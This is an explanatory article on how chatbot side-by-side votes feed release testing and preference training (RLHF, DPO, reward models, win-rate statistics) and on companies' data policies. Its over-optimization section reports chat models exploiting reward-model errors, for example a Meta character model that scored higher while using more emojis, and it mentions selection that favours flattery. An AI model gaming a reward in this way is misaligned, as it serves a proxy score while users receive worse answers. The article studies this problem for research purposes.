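# Do Side-by-Side Choices in Chatbots Train the Model? Release Testing, Preference Data and What Is Publicly Known

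## What happens when a chatbot asks which answer you prefer

OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, sometimes shows two answers to the same prompt (the text the user typed) and asks the user to pick the better one. Google does the same in AI Studio, a website for trying out its Gemini models. This is called a side-by-side comparison. The user's choice can help the company decide whether to release a new model, become training material for a later one, or both. Outsiders have trouble finding out how any particular choice was used, and a company may be free to use a choice in some way without having done so.

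### The record of a choice

Google's *Feedback*, the public policy for AI Studio, clearly lists what the company keeps when a user votes. Google stores the prompt and the conversation before it, any files the user uploaded, both answers, and the vote. It also keeps technical details, including which model produced the response and the parameters it ran with.

*Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), a study of how to learn from comparison screens like ChatGPT's, reduces the record of each comparison to four items: a prompt, two answers, and a label of 1 or 0 showing which answer the person preferred. Researchers call a collection of such records preference data, and those four items can be enough to train a model. A test of one model against another also needs the name of the model that wrote each answer.

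Whether a vote can be used for training also depends on the user's account settings. *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (The AI Downside, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has a setting named "Improve the model for everyone", which is on unless the user turns it off. A company that honours such a setting has to check it before training on anything from the account, but not before counting a vote, since counting doesn't change the model.

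### Comparisons, A/B tests and thumbs

People often call the two-answer screen A/B testing, though strictly an A/B test assigns users at random to different versions of a product and compares how the groups behave. Each user may see only one version. A user on OpenAI's forum uses the looser sense to complain about the screen in *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, and Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from a course on training language models, files a picture of the ChatGPT screen under "A/B testing in production". *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an A/B test in the strict sense. Meta split users of its Meta AI chatbot among three models and counted how often each group put a heart emoji on a reply, so users didn't have to compare answers.

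In a side-by-side comparison, the same person judges both answers to the same question, so one group asking easier questions than the other cannot skew the result. An A/B test can measure things that a single choice cannot, such as whether people come back the following week. Companies also combine the two methods. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a post about a ChatGPT update that the company had to withdraw, lists side-by-side preferences among the figures OpenAI reviews when it runs an A/B test on a small number of users.

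A thumbs rating is a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer, so it doesn't show whether the user would have preferred a different one. A side-by-side choice shows which of two answers the user preferred, but not whether either was good. In *Stupid Feature*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user objects to having to choose between two wrong answers. A model can still learn from such a pair if it is judged well, because the chosen answer only has to be better than the other, as Lambert explains in his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

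### Where the two answers come from

The two answers may come from two different models, or from one model that the company has run twice. A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same prompt can give different text each time. Similar answers don't necessarily come from the same model. Lambert's textbook reproduces a ChatGPT screen with two answers that were very close in content but came from different beta versions. The two answers described in *Stupid Feature* differed only in the capitalization of the first word, but they too may have come from different models.

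A release test, meaning any measurement that helps decide whether a new model replaces the current one, has to compare answers from different models. If a thousand people compare two answers from the same model, the expected split is 500 to 500 however good the model is, because neither side has an advantage. If one answer comes from the current model and the other from its proposed replacement, a split of 560 to 440 is evidence that people prefer one model over the other.

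Training pairs can come from one model or two. In the setup that Cai and Li treat as standard, both answers come from the model in training, and each choice shows which answer that model should give more often. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta instead took the two answers to each prompt from different models, partly to make the data more varied. Lambert adds that the answers should come from the model in training or closely related models, since models differ in their writing habits. A current model and its successor will often meet that condition, so pairs that a company collected for a release test may also work well for training.

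Cai and Li also use two models to estimate how attentive each user is. Users have no incentive to judge carefully, and some click at random, which pulls any result towards an even split. If one model is known to be stronger, attentive users will pick its answers more often over many comparisons, while careless users will pick them about half the time. The company can then drop the careless users' choices from the training data.

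### Four uses

In a release test, the choice counts as a vote on a candidate model, a trained version that the company is considering for release. The candidate's win rate is the share of comparisons in which people prefer its answer. OpenAI collects this kind of evidence late in the process, according to its 2025 post. It first trains a candidate, runs its own evaluations and safety checks, and has experts try the model. If the candidate looks like an improvement, OpenAI then tests it on a small number of users. The votes in such a test help the company decide whether to release the candidate to everyone else, but they don't change the candidate itself.

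The company can also use many of these choices to train a model, which means adjusting the numbers inside it, called weights. It can build a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people prefer, and use its scores to guide training. Or it can use direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the chat model on the preference data without a separate reward model. ChatGPT users' choices have apparently been used for training, since people involved in training GPT-4o told the Wall Street Journal, in *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, that head-to-head comparisons had helped train it.

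A third use is testing models without live users. A company can hold some choices back from training and check how often a reward model predicts them correctly. It can also train a model to predict user reactions and use it to judge candidates that no user has tried. Han and colleagues trained such a predictor on heart reactions. They used it to score several candidates' answers to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the rates of heart reactions that the same candidates later received in A/B tests. The correlation across ten versions was 0.95, and the team concluded that Meta could block a release based on the predictor's score, alongside checks on safety and accuracy. A heart is a reaction to a single answer, but the procedure doesn't require that, so a predictor trained on side-by-side choices could be used in the same way.

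Choices can also inform decisions about the product around the model. GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT with a router, a component that decided whether a fast model or a slower reasoning model should handle a request. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 system card* describes the router as continuously trained on signals that include "preference rates for responses". That phrase could include side-by-side choices, but it doesn't establish that they were the source. OpenAI later withdrew the router from free users and $5 subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits*.

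One record can serve several of these uses. Han and colleagues propose using a predictor to decide whether a model should be released, and they use the same predictor as a reward in training. A careful company avoids testing a model on the same choices it was trained on, because the result would overstate its performance. Companies usually keep some data out of training for this reason. They can still use votes from this month's release test to train next year's model without causing this problem.

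Users cannot tell from the screen whether their choice will be used for release testing or for training. According to the forum threads, the wording on the ChatGPT screen changed from a promise that the choice would improve ChatGPT to a mention of feedback on a new version. The newer wording suggests a release test but does not rule out training.

### How choices train a model

This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a chat model is trained to produce answers that a reward model scores highly. Learning from paired choices is older than ChatGPT. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents on tasks for which a score is hard to write down. They showed contractors pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and asked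 which was better. The contractors took three to five seconds on a typical pair, and could declare a tie or decline to compare. Each judgement was stored in a database as two clips and a choice, which is very nearly the record that a chatbot company stores today.

A neural network then learned to predict the contractors' choices, and the robot or game player practised using its predictions instead of waiting for a person's feedback. This made the method practical, because people had to give feedback on less than one per cent of the interactions. About an hour of their time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

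OpenAI brought the approach to a general text assistant with InstructGPT, ChatGPT's immediate forerunner. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, set out three steps:

1. People write examples. A team of about 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample prompts, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them.
2. People compare answers, and a reward model learns from the comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, which yields from 6 to 36 pairs for each prompt. The reward model takes in a prompt and an answer and gives back one number, higher for answers that the contractors would probably prefer.
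3. The chat model practises. It answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty holds the model close to its starting point, so that it does not drift towards answers that only exploit the reward model's mistakes.

In the third step, a model trained on a few tens of thousands of ranked prompts scores the individual answers, and no person judges them. The contractors' preferences, wise or not, therefore influence every answer the chatbot practises. Two contractors agreed about 73 per cent of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also used the contractors for evaluation, on prompts from customers whose data had not been used in training. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 in 85 per cent of those comparisons.

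When OpenAI (2022) introduced ChatGPT, it described the same method with somewhat different data. Human trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, with suggestions from a model. For the reward model, OpenAI picked chatbot messages at random from trainers' conversations with it, generated several alternatives for each and had the trainers rank them. OpenAI then applied reinforcement learning and repeated the cycle several times. The comparisons behind the first ChatGPT therefore came from annotators paid to judge answers under written guidelines, before the public had used the chatbot.

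Annotators still rate chatbot answers. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, an investigation for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reports that OpenAI is hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user seems to want, and rate and criticise a set of answers. A user's question can therefore help improve the model through a contractor's judgement, even if the user never saw a second answer.

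Annotators' and users' choices are not interchangeable, because annotators follow instructions that define what they are choosing. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) had Anthropic's paid crowdworkers pick the more helpful answer in one task and the more harmful one in another, which probed for bad behaviour. Users are mostly just asked which answer they prefer. As Cai and Li point out, users know better than any contractor what they were asking for, but the company has far fewer ways to check their choices.

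### After the click

Choosing an answer does not immediately change the model's weights, but it may change the rest of the conversation. Lambert notes that when people give preferences partway through a chat, the chat traditionally continues from the chosen answer. Later replies may then pick up that answer's tone or length because it is now part of the model's input, which can look like learning even though the model is the same.

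A choice can affect the model itself only after a training run, which uses many choices to produce new weights that the company must then deploy. Bai and colleagues did this roughly once a week, with crowdworkers' choices. Cursor, which makes a programming tool, has published a much faster cycle. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes collecting billions of tokens (the short pieces of text a model works in) from users' interactions with the current version of Cursor's coding model, turning their reactions into rewards, adjusting the weights, checking the result against a set of tests and deploying it. The process takes about five hours. It uses what users do in the course of their work, not side-by-side choices, and each update still needs a large batch of data because individual reactions are so noisy.

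A vote in a release test instead takes effect on the day the company switches models. The winning model's training may have ended well before then, because the company had to finish that version before it could show anyone its answers.

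## How a choice becomes a release score or a training signal

In a release test, the company uses people's choices to score whole models, while in training it uses them to score individual answers. The same formula, from 1952, can turn choices into scores for either purpose.

### Counting votes

In the earlier example of 1,000 people choosing between the current model and a candidate, a split of 560 to 440 gives the candidate a win rate of 56 per cent. Another 1,000 users would probably give a slightly different figure. The standard error estimates how far such figures typically fall from the true win rate:

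standard error = √(p × (1 − p) / n)

Here p is the win rate and n is the number of comparisons, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 53 to 59 per cent. That range excludes 50 per cent, so the company can be fairly confident that people prefer the candidate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, recommends the Wilson interval, which is more accurate for win rates near 0 or 100 per cent but gives almost the same range in this example.

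Smaller leads take far more votes to detect. Before a test, the company has to decide how often it is willing to be wrong. A common choice is a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference that is real, which statisticians call the test's power. The number of comparisons is then roughly:

n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ²

The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent limit on false alarms, the 0.84 from the 80 per cent power, and the 0.25 from the randomness of a single near-even vote. δ is the distance between the true win rate and 50 per cent. If the true win rate is 52 per cent, δ is 0.02 and the company needs about 4,900 comparisons to distinguish it from 50 per cent. A true win rate of 51 per cent requires four times as many.

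*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) uses a stricter standard of 90 per cent power, which raises the number of votes needed for 52 per cent to about 6,600. Lee also examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare anonymous models. Among pairs of models with at least 200 votes, 17.6 per cent were within ten points of an even split. In that range, a few hundred votes are often too few to show which model people prefer, so an inconclusive test may mean that too few people voted, not that the models are equally good. These sample sizes are too low if the same users vote repeatedly, because the formula treats every vote as independent.

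It also assumes that the company looks at the result only once, after a number of votes fixed in advance. If the company checks every day and stops as soon as the candidate has a convincing lead, it is more likely to stop on a lead that arose by chance. *Sample Efficient Ranking of Language Models Using Pairwise Comparisons* (Basu Roy Chowdhury, Kidambi and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that avoids this problem and can stop after any vote. It works like a gambler's bankroll that starts at 1. With a bet suited to a 56 per cent win rate, each vote for the candidate multiplies the bankroll by 1.12, and each vote against multiplies it by 0.88. The company can declare the candidate better when the bankroll reaches 20. If the two models are equally good, the bankroll doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. If the true win rate is 56 per cent, reaching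 20 takes a little over 400 votes on average.

The team also chose which models to compare and which prompts to use, favouring prompts likely to produce a clear preference. Overall, it ranked models with about 7 to 22 per cent of the full evaluation budget. A company testing on live users would get only part of that saving, because the users write the prompts.

### From a win rate to a score

A win rate describes one pair of models. To put many models on one scale, researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each of them a score, r, and predicts the result of a comparison from the difference:

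P(A beats B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The sigmoid function turns any number into a probability. If the scores are equal, A has a 50 per cent chance of winning, and the chance approaches 100 per cent as A's lead grows. Conversely, if A's chance of winning is p, its lead is the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), or log-odds for short.

xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), a release announcement, gives the new chatbot model a win rate of 64.78 per cent over its predecessor. The odds are 0.6478 / 0.3522, or about 1.84 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 1.84 is about 0.61. Many leaderboards use the Elo scale instead, which comes from chess and sets 400 points equal to odds of ten to one. To convert, multiply the log-odds by 400 / ln(10), or about 174, which in this case gives about 106 Elo points. That figure says how often people preferred the new model, but not how strongly.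 A model that is slightly better on most prompts can have the same score as one that is much better on some and worse on others.

The sample sizes here follow from the formula above, at 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power:

| True win rate | Log-odds | Elo lead | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 7 | about 19,600 |
| 52% | 0.08 | 14 | about 4,900 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 35 | about 780 |
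| 60% | 0.41 | 70 | about 200 |
| 64.78% | 0.61 | 106 | about 90 |

Scores can predict the results of comparisons that nobody has made. If model A beats B 64.78 per cent of the time and B beats C 60 per cent of the time, the two score differences add up to about 1, so A should beat C about 73 per cent of the time. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) fit scores for more than 50 models by finding the set of scores that makes the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so they fix one model's score at zero and measure the others relative to it.

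The prediction fails if people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, because no set of scores can describe that pattern. Lambert warns that people's preferences on complex questions can be circular in this way.

### Teaching a reward model

A reward model also gives out Bradley-Terry scores, but to answers instead of models. Its training starts from a measure of how badly it predicted a person's choice, known as the loss:

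loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the reward model gives one answer a score of 1.0 and the other 0.6. The difference is 0.4, so the predicted chance that a person will choose the first answer is about 0.60. If the person does choose it, the loss is −log(0.60), or about 0.51. If the person chooses the other answer, the loss is −log(0.40), or about 0.91. (Here, as in the other losses below, log means the natural logarithm.)

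Training then adjusts the network to make the loss smaller, which raises the score of the chosen answer and lowers the score of the rejected one. The adjustment is larger when the choice had a lower predicted probability. It is proportional to 0.40 if the person picks the first answer, which had a predicted probability of 0.60, and to 0.60 if the person picks the second. If 60 people out of 100 choose the first answer and 40 choose the second, the adjustments cancel out, because 60 × 0.40 equals 40 × 0.60. The scores therefore settle where the prediction matches the split among people. A release test with the same split would give two models the same difference in score as these two answers.

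To change one answer's score, the training algorithm changes the reward model's weights, which also affects the scores of other answers. If people repeatedly choose answers that start with a short summary, the reward model may start giving such answers higher scores, even on subjects that none of those people asked about. This makes a limited number of choices useful for an unlimited number of prompts, but anything the model learns wrongly can affect its scores on those prompts too.

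Individual choices can be noisy and still train a useful reward model, though the noise can make them a poor test of whether the training worked. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In one experiment, three paid annotators judged each pair of answers. A reward model trained on one randomly chosen judgement per pair was as accurate as one trained only on pairs where all three agreed. Each predicted about 71 per cent of the unanimous judgements, compared with 67 per cent for the starting model. When the team tested the reward models on single judgements instead, noise almost hid the improvement.

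### From the reward model to the chat model

When the chat model is trained against the reward model, the training algorithm needs a baseline for judging which scores are high. In GRPO, a widely used version of the method, the chat model writes several answers to each prompt, and the algorithm compares each score with their average. If three answers score 1.0, 0.6 and 0.2, the average is 0.6, so the algorithm makes the first answer more likely, makes the third less likely, and makes no adjustment for the second. It also limits how far a single update can move the probabilities. The chat model then writes new answers with its updated weights, and the cycle repeats.

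Over the whole run, the algorithm tries to maximize:

average reward − β × KL divergence

KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for its answers have moved from those of a reference model, usually the version from the start of this training stage. The company chooses β, which sets the strength of the penalty for this movement.

That setting determines how strongly training amplifies a preference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a known result about the ideal outcome of such training. Each answer's original probability is multiplied by e^(reward / β), and all the probabilities are then rescaled to add up to one. Take the answers that scored 1.0 and 0.6, and suppose that the chat model originally gave each of them half the time. With β set to 1, the trained model gives the first answer about 60 per cent of the time, which matches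 the split among people. With β set to 0.1, it gives the first answer about 98 per cent of the time, even though only a modest majority of people chose it.

### Training without a reward model

DPO reaches the same mathematical goal by a shorter route. If the ideal training multiplies an answer's probability by an amount that depends on its reward, one can work backwards and calculate the reward from the change in probability. The calculation leaves an unknown term, but this term is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels out when one answer's reward is subtracted from another's. Rafailov and colleagues put the result into the reward model's loss:

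DPO loss = −log sigmoid(β × [log(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − log(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected))])

Here π is the probability that the chat model in training gives to an answer, and π_ref is the probability under the reference model. The two models are identical at the start, so the term in square brackets is zero and the loss is about 0.69. Training lowers the loss by making the chosen answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, and it adjusts the model more when the model has the pair in the wrong order. With β at 0.1, a predicted preference of 60 per cent requires the bracketed term to equal 4. The odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one must then rise about 55-fold, which takes an even split to 98 per cent, as in the earlier example.

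DPO is simpler and takes less computing power because it doesn't need a reward model or generate new answers during training. OpenAI has offered it to customers who want to adapt its models, but is now closing that service.

Standard DPO, however, learns only from answers that someone has already compared. A reward model can score new answers that the chat model generates for new prompts. Nie and colleagues used DPO for small, urgent fixes to safety and style, and relied mainly on reinforcement learning to make the characters more engaging.

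### Choosing a model is also a form of optimization

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), a study of Chatbot Arena, developers typically finish with several variants of a model, each better at some tasks, and a clear lead in people's votes can decide which one they release. Some developers have tested many variants privately on the site. Picking the variant that people like best is a form of optimization, even if nobody trains on the votes.

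One way to compare selection with training is to count the bits of information each can pass on. A bit is the information in a yes-or-no answer when both answers are equally likely. Picking one of n candidates conveys at most log2(n) bits, which is one bit for two candidates and about 3.3 for ten. Extra votes make the choice more reliable but don't raise this limit, because only which candidate wins affects what the company releases. In training, each pair can carry up to one bit, so a million pairs can carry up to a million bits. The real figure is lower because people make mistakes and many choices are predictable. If each choice identified the better answer only three times in four, a million choices could still carry up to about 190,000 bits.

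Training can use this information to change how the model handles one kind of prompt. A release test only lets the company choose among whole models. If the most popular candidate writes better code but also flatters users more, the company gets both, and it can't choose a quality that none of the candidates has. Even so, the few bits of information that decide between candidates can matter a great deal, because the candidates may differ on almost every prompt.

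#### How much of the winner's lead is luck

Suppose ten candidates are all as good as the current model, and the company tests each one against it with 1,000 votes. Each measured win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 points. The highest of the ten results will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above the true value of 50 per cent, so the top-scoring candidate will appear to win about 52.4 per cent of comparisons through luck alone. The expected lead is about 0.56 standard errors with two candidates and 2.51 with a hundred, so each added candidate increases it by less than the one before.

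*The Leaderboard Illusion* describes a test in which researchers entered two identical copies of a model in Chatbot Arena. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052. The margins of error were about 20 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point gap.

Real candidates do differ, and then only part of the lead is luck. A formula from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the split when quality and noise both follow a bell curve:

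expected real lead = measured lead × variance of true quality / (variance of true quality + variance of noise)

Suppose ten candidates' true win rates have a standard deviation of 2 points. With 1,000 votes for each candidate, the winner will appear to be about 3.9 points above the average candidate. About 2.4 of those points are real and 1.5 are luck. With 10,000 votes each, the apparent lead falls to about 3.2 points, but the real lead rises to about 3.0 because the extra votes make it more likely that a better candidate wins.

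Statisticians call this the winner's curse. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) describes it as a common problem in A/B tests, where companies use the same experiment to choose a product change and to estimate its benefit. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between identifying the best option and knowing how good it is. A company can pick the best option and still overestimate its benefit. The estimate matters more when the company has to decide whether the winner is good enough to replace the current model. The company can then retest the winner with fresh votes, or reduce the estimate to allow for luck.

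#### Repeated selection

Selection becomes more powerful when a company repeats it. Suppose the company develops ten new candidates from each winner, and each round brings the same real gain of 2.4 points, or about 17 Elo points. After six rounds, the model should be about 100 Elo points ahead of the original and beat it in about 64 per cent of comparisons, which is close to the lead xAI reported for Grok 4.1. Choosing one of ten candidates six times allows a million possible sequences of winners, so the choices carry about 20 bits of information, although the company built only 60 candidates. Equal gains in every round require each new group of candidates to vary as much as the last, which becomes harder once the easy improvements are gone.

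The effect of a consistent taste among voters accumulates from round to round. If they slightly favour longer answers, every round tends to select for length, even if nobody at the company wants longer answers and no vote enters the training data. Luck doesn't accumulate in the same way, because each round uses fresh votes.

Companies can also use A/B tests to choose training recipes, meaning the methods and data mixtures used to produce a model. Nie and colleagues tested every model update and promising changes to the recipe this way. One test compared GRPO with a version of DPO in which the chat model writes new answers during training. Both models started from the same checkpoint and trained on the same data. The GRPO model did 1.52 per cent better on engagement breadth, a measure of how regularly people used the product, and Meta switched to GRPO. In another test, training on prompts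 from recent conversations worked better than using older prompts. The users in these tests influenced how Meta trained later models, whether or not their own conversations became training data.

### When a higher score means a worse answer

A reward model only approximates people's preferences, and a chat model can learn to exploit its errors. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two are common, with true quality of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a true quality of 0.4, and the chat model gives it only 2 per cent of the time. A faulty reward model ranks the two common answers correctly but gives its highest score to the rare one. The fault is easy to miss before training because the rare answer seldom appears, but training then makes that answer more common. If the rare answer's reward were 0.1 higher than the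 best answer's and β were 0.025, its odds against the best answer would rise from about 1 in 25 to more than 2 to 1.

Researchers call this over-optimization. Measuring it with people would take an enormous number of judgements, so in 2022 Gao and colleagues used a large "gold" reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized answers against those smaller models. They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the chat model writes n answers and the one the small reward model scores highest is kept. With both methods, the gold score rose and then fell, even as the small reward model's score kept improving.

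They fitted a curve to each method:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

d is the square root of the KL divergence, so it measures how far optimization has moved the answers from the starting model. α describes the early gain and β the later loss (this β is not the earlier penalty setting). For best-of-n, the gold score peaks when d equals α / 2β. The team worked out the curve from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000.

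Gao and colleagues suggest that the main cause of the fall is answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, longer answers may be better throughout that data, so the reward model keeps giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length has stopped helping. The kind of luck that affects release tests can't explain the fall. If the reward model's errors were only random noise that followed a bell curve, choosing higher-scoring answers would always bring some real gain, though less than expected.

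In these experiments, the KL penalty worked much like stopping training early. It didn't produce better answers for a given distance from the starting model, though the team warned that this might depend on the settings. DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods.

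More comparisons help, but with sharply diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as:

√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the company allows. If K isn't what limits the gain, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only about 40 per cent. Raising K, which lets the chat model move further, helps only if there are enough comparisons to guide it. The pattern held when the team added enough noise to change about a third of the choices, but an AI model made all the choices, so the results may differ with people.

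Aouad and colleagues conclude that training on preferences behaves much like picking the best of many random scores using noisy comparisons, which is also what a release test does. The million bits in a million training pairs let training find better answers to many different prompts, while a release test picks one model for all prompts. But the expected gain from picking the best of n scores grows only roughly as √(2 log n) when n is large, so those bits don't make training hundreds of thousands of times more effective than a 3.3-bit release decision.

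Over-optimization also happens in live products. Nie and colleagues report a case involving the twelfth version of Meta's character model. Before release, a reward model scored its answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7 per cent of comparisons on prompts from users, but in only 43.7 per cent on prompts from internal testers. In the A/B test, engagement breadth barely changed, and engagement depth, a measure of how much active users engaged, fell by 2.9 per cent. The new version also used far more emojis. The team now treats a reward-model win rate above 65 per cent as a warning sign, although this limit is based on a handful of releases.

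This is why the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises developers to check a trained model against human judgements kept out of training. A release test with live users can serve as such a check, but only for qualities that affect users' choices or behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold model's preferences were correct by definition, but real people sometimes choose an answer that only looks better, and the results of a test that counts their choices will include those mistakes.

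Developers can also retrain the reward model on fresh comparisons of the chat model's latest answers. According to Gao and colleagues' formula, the benefit grows with the logarithm of the number of rounds, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports that retraining slows over-optimization but brings smaller gains each time. But reward models go out of date. Nie and colleagues trained one on data up to September 2024. It predicted 72.5 per cent of annotators' choices in that month's batch of finished conversations, but only 57.5 per cent in December's. A company that keeps training its chatbot therefore has a reason to keep collecting comparisons, even if it already has millions.

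## What company policies allow

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI publish terms covering what they may do with users' ratings. Most of these terms refer to feedback in general and give a thumbs rating as the example. Only Google's AI Studio policy names side-by-side choices. Users of the other chatbots have to infer whether picking one of two answers counts as feedback.

A company can count a vote in a release test without the conversation, but it needs both to train a model. So a policy has to cover what the company may do with the vote and whether voting gives it permission to use the conversation.

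### Conversations that companies can already use

Many users have given permission for training before they rate anything. According to OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT*, a help page from November 2026, the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default for personal Free, Plus and Pro accounts. While it is on, OpenAI may train on the user's conversations, whether or not the user rates them.

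Turning the setting off doesn't cover everything. Voice mode has its own control, and so does the extra material that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, collects from a user's working environment. People who use ChatGPT without signing in have to change the setting in each browser. Even with the setting off, OpenAI may train on sessions from Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users access for sensitive security work, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse. In *How your data is used to improve model performance*, as it stood in August 2026, OpenAI promises only that it will not train on new conversations after a user opts out, which leaves earlier ones available.

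The other companies have similar controls. Google's is called "Keep activity". The *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, updated in October 2026, says that Google may train on chats when the setting is on and stops using future chats for training when it is off, unless the user sends feedback. The setting doesn't stop Google from anonymising chats and using the resulting data to improve its services. In an FAQ for users of its chatbot Grok, xAI (2025) describes a setting called "Improve the model". People who use Grok without logging in may have no way to opt out, except in the EU and the UK.

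Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* (2025), which took effect that February, allowed the company to train on a conversation with its chatbot, Claude, only if its systems had flagged the conversation for safety review, the user had reported it (for instance through the feedback buttons), or the user had otherwise opted in. Since a policy change in October 2025, Anthropic may also train on the chats of users on personal plans who agree to it. It keeps these users' data for five years, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. Clicking a feedback button is therefore no longer the main way an ordinary Claude conversation becomes available for training, but it still matters for users who refused.

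### What a rating releases after opting out

OpenAI, Google and xAI each let users opt out of training, but make an exception when a user gives feedback. In its August 2026 article, OpenAI warns that if an opted-out user gives feedback, "the entire conversation associated with that feedback" may be used for training. If a user turned off training, discussed a medical problem for an hour and then gave a thumbs-up to a joke at the end, OpenAI would be allowed to train on the whole conversation.

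A page with the same title on OpenAI's main website, dated 13 March 2026, doesn't include this warning, though the exception is older than that page. The blog post *Don’t even “Dismiss” the “How is Claude doing this session?” prompt* (2025) had already quoted almost the same sentence from OpenAI, and the June 2026 version of the Help Center article still included it. Anyone who read only the March page would reasonably have thought that opting out also covered conversations they rated.

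If Keep activity is off and the user sends feedback, Google collects the feedback along with context that includes the last 24 hours of the user's chats, some of which may have nothing to do with the rated answer. It also collects any files in those chats and any data the chatbot fetched from connected apps, such as email. OpenAI's exception covers only one conversation, but that conversation may go back months.

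xAI's exception is shorter and less clear. xAI tells users who have opted out that if they later volunteer feedback, "that feedback may be used for training purposes". It doesn't explain whether "that feedback" means the rating or the conversation as well. A thumbs-down is of little use for training without the answer it refers to, so xAI probably means at least some of the text, but the wording leaves this open.

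Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*, as of December 2025, gives more detail about thumbs ratings. Anthropic stores the entire related conversation for up to five years and removes the link to the user's ID before using it. It may use the conversation to do research, study how people behave, or train models. It doesn't combine the feedback with the user's other conversations, and it leaves out raw content from connected services such as Google Drive, unless the user copied that content into the chat.

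#### Removing the user's name

Removing user IDs protects privacy but does little to limit training, because a preference record doesn't need to identify the person. Without IDs, the company may be unable to tell which votes came from the same user, which it would need to know to find careless voters with Cai and Li's method. It can avoid this problem by giving each user a substitute identifier.

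It can also become harder for users to withdraw their data once it has been reviewed. Google keeps feedback that its staff have reviewed for up to three years, separately from the user's account, according to *Send feedback or report a problem with Gemini Apps* as of April 2026. Deleting one's Gemini history doesn't delete chats that reviewers have already seen because, according to Google's privacy notice, those chats are no longer connected to the account.

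A time limit on storage also doesn't undo training that has already happened. Anthropic says in its notice on model training, as of November 2026, that it may reuse the same training material for newer models, so one rated conversation could contribute to several versions of Claude.

### Whether a side-by-side choice counts as feedback

OpenAI's help pages don't mention the two-answer screen. The best evidence for how OpenAI classifies a choice is the screen's wording, which users have copied into complaints on OpenAI's forum. In *Stupid Feature*, the screen reads, "Which response do you prefer? Your choice will help make ChatGPT better." In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, it reads, "You're giving feedback on a new version of ChatGPT." The first thread calls Google's chatbot Bard, a name Google dropped in early 2024, and the second mentions GPT-4o, which came out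 that May. So the second wording is probably newer, although OpenAI may have used both for a time. Another thread, *Recent messages gone after the "i prefer this response"*, gives the button's label.

The older wording could refer to training or to release testing. The newer wording is more useful for interpreting the policy, because OpenAI's opt-out has an exception for "giving feedback." If the screen and the help page use "feedback" in the same sense, choosing an answer allows OpenAI to train on the whole conversation even if the user has opted out, just as a thumbs rating does.

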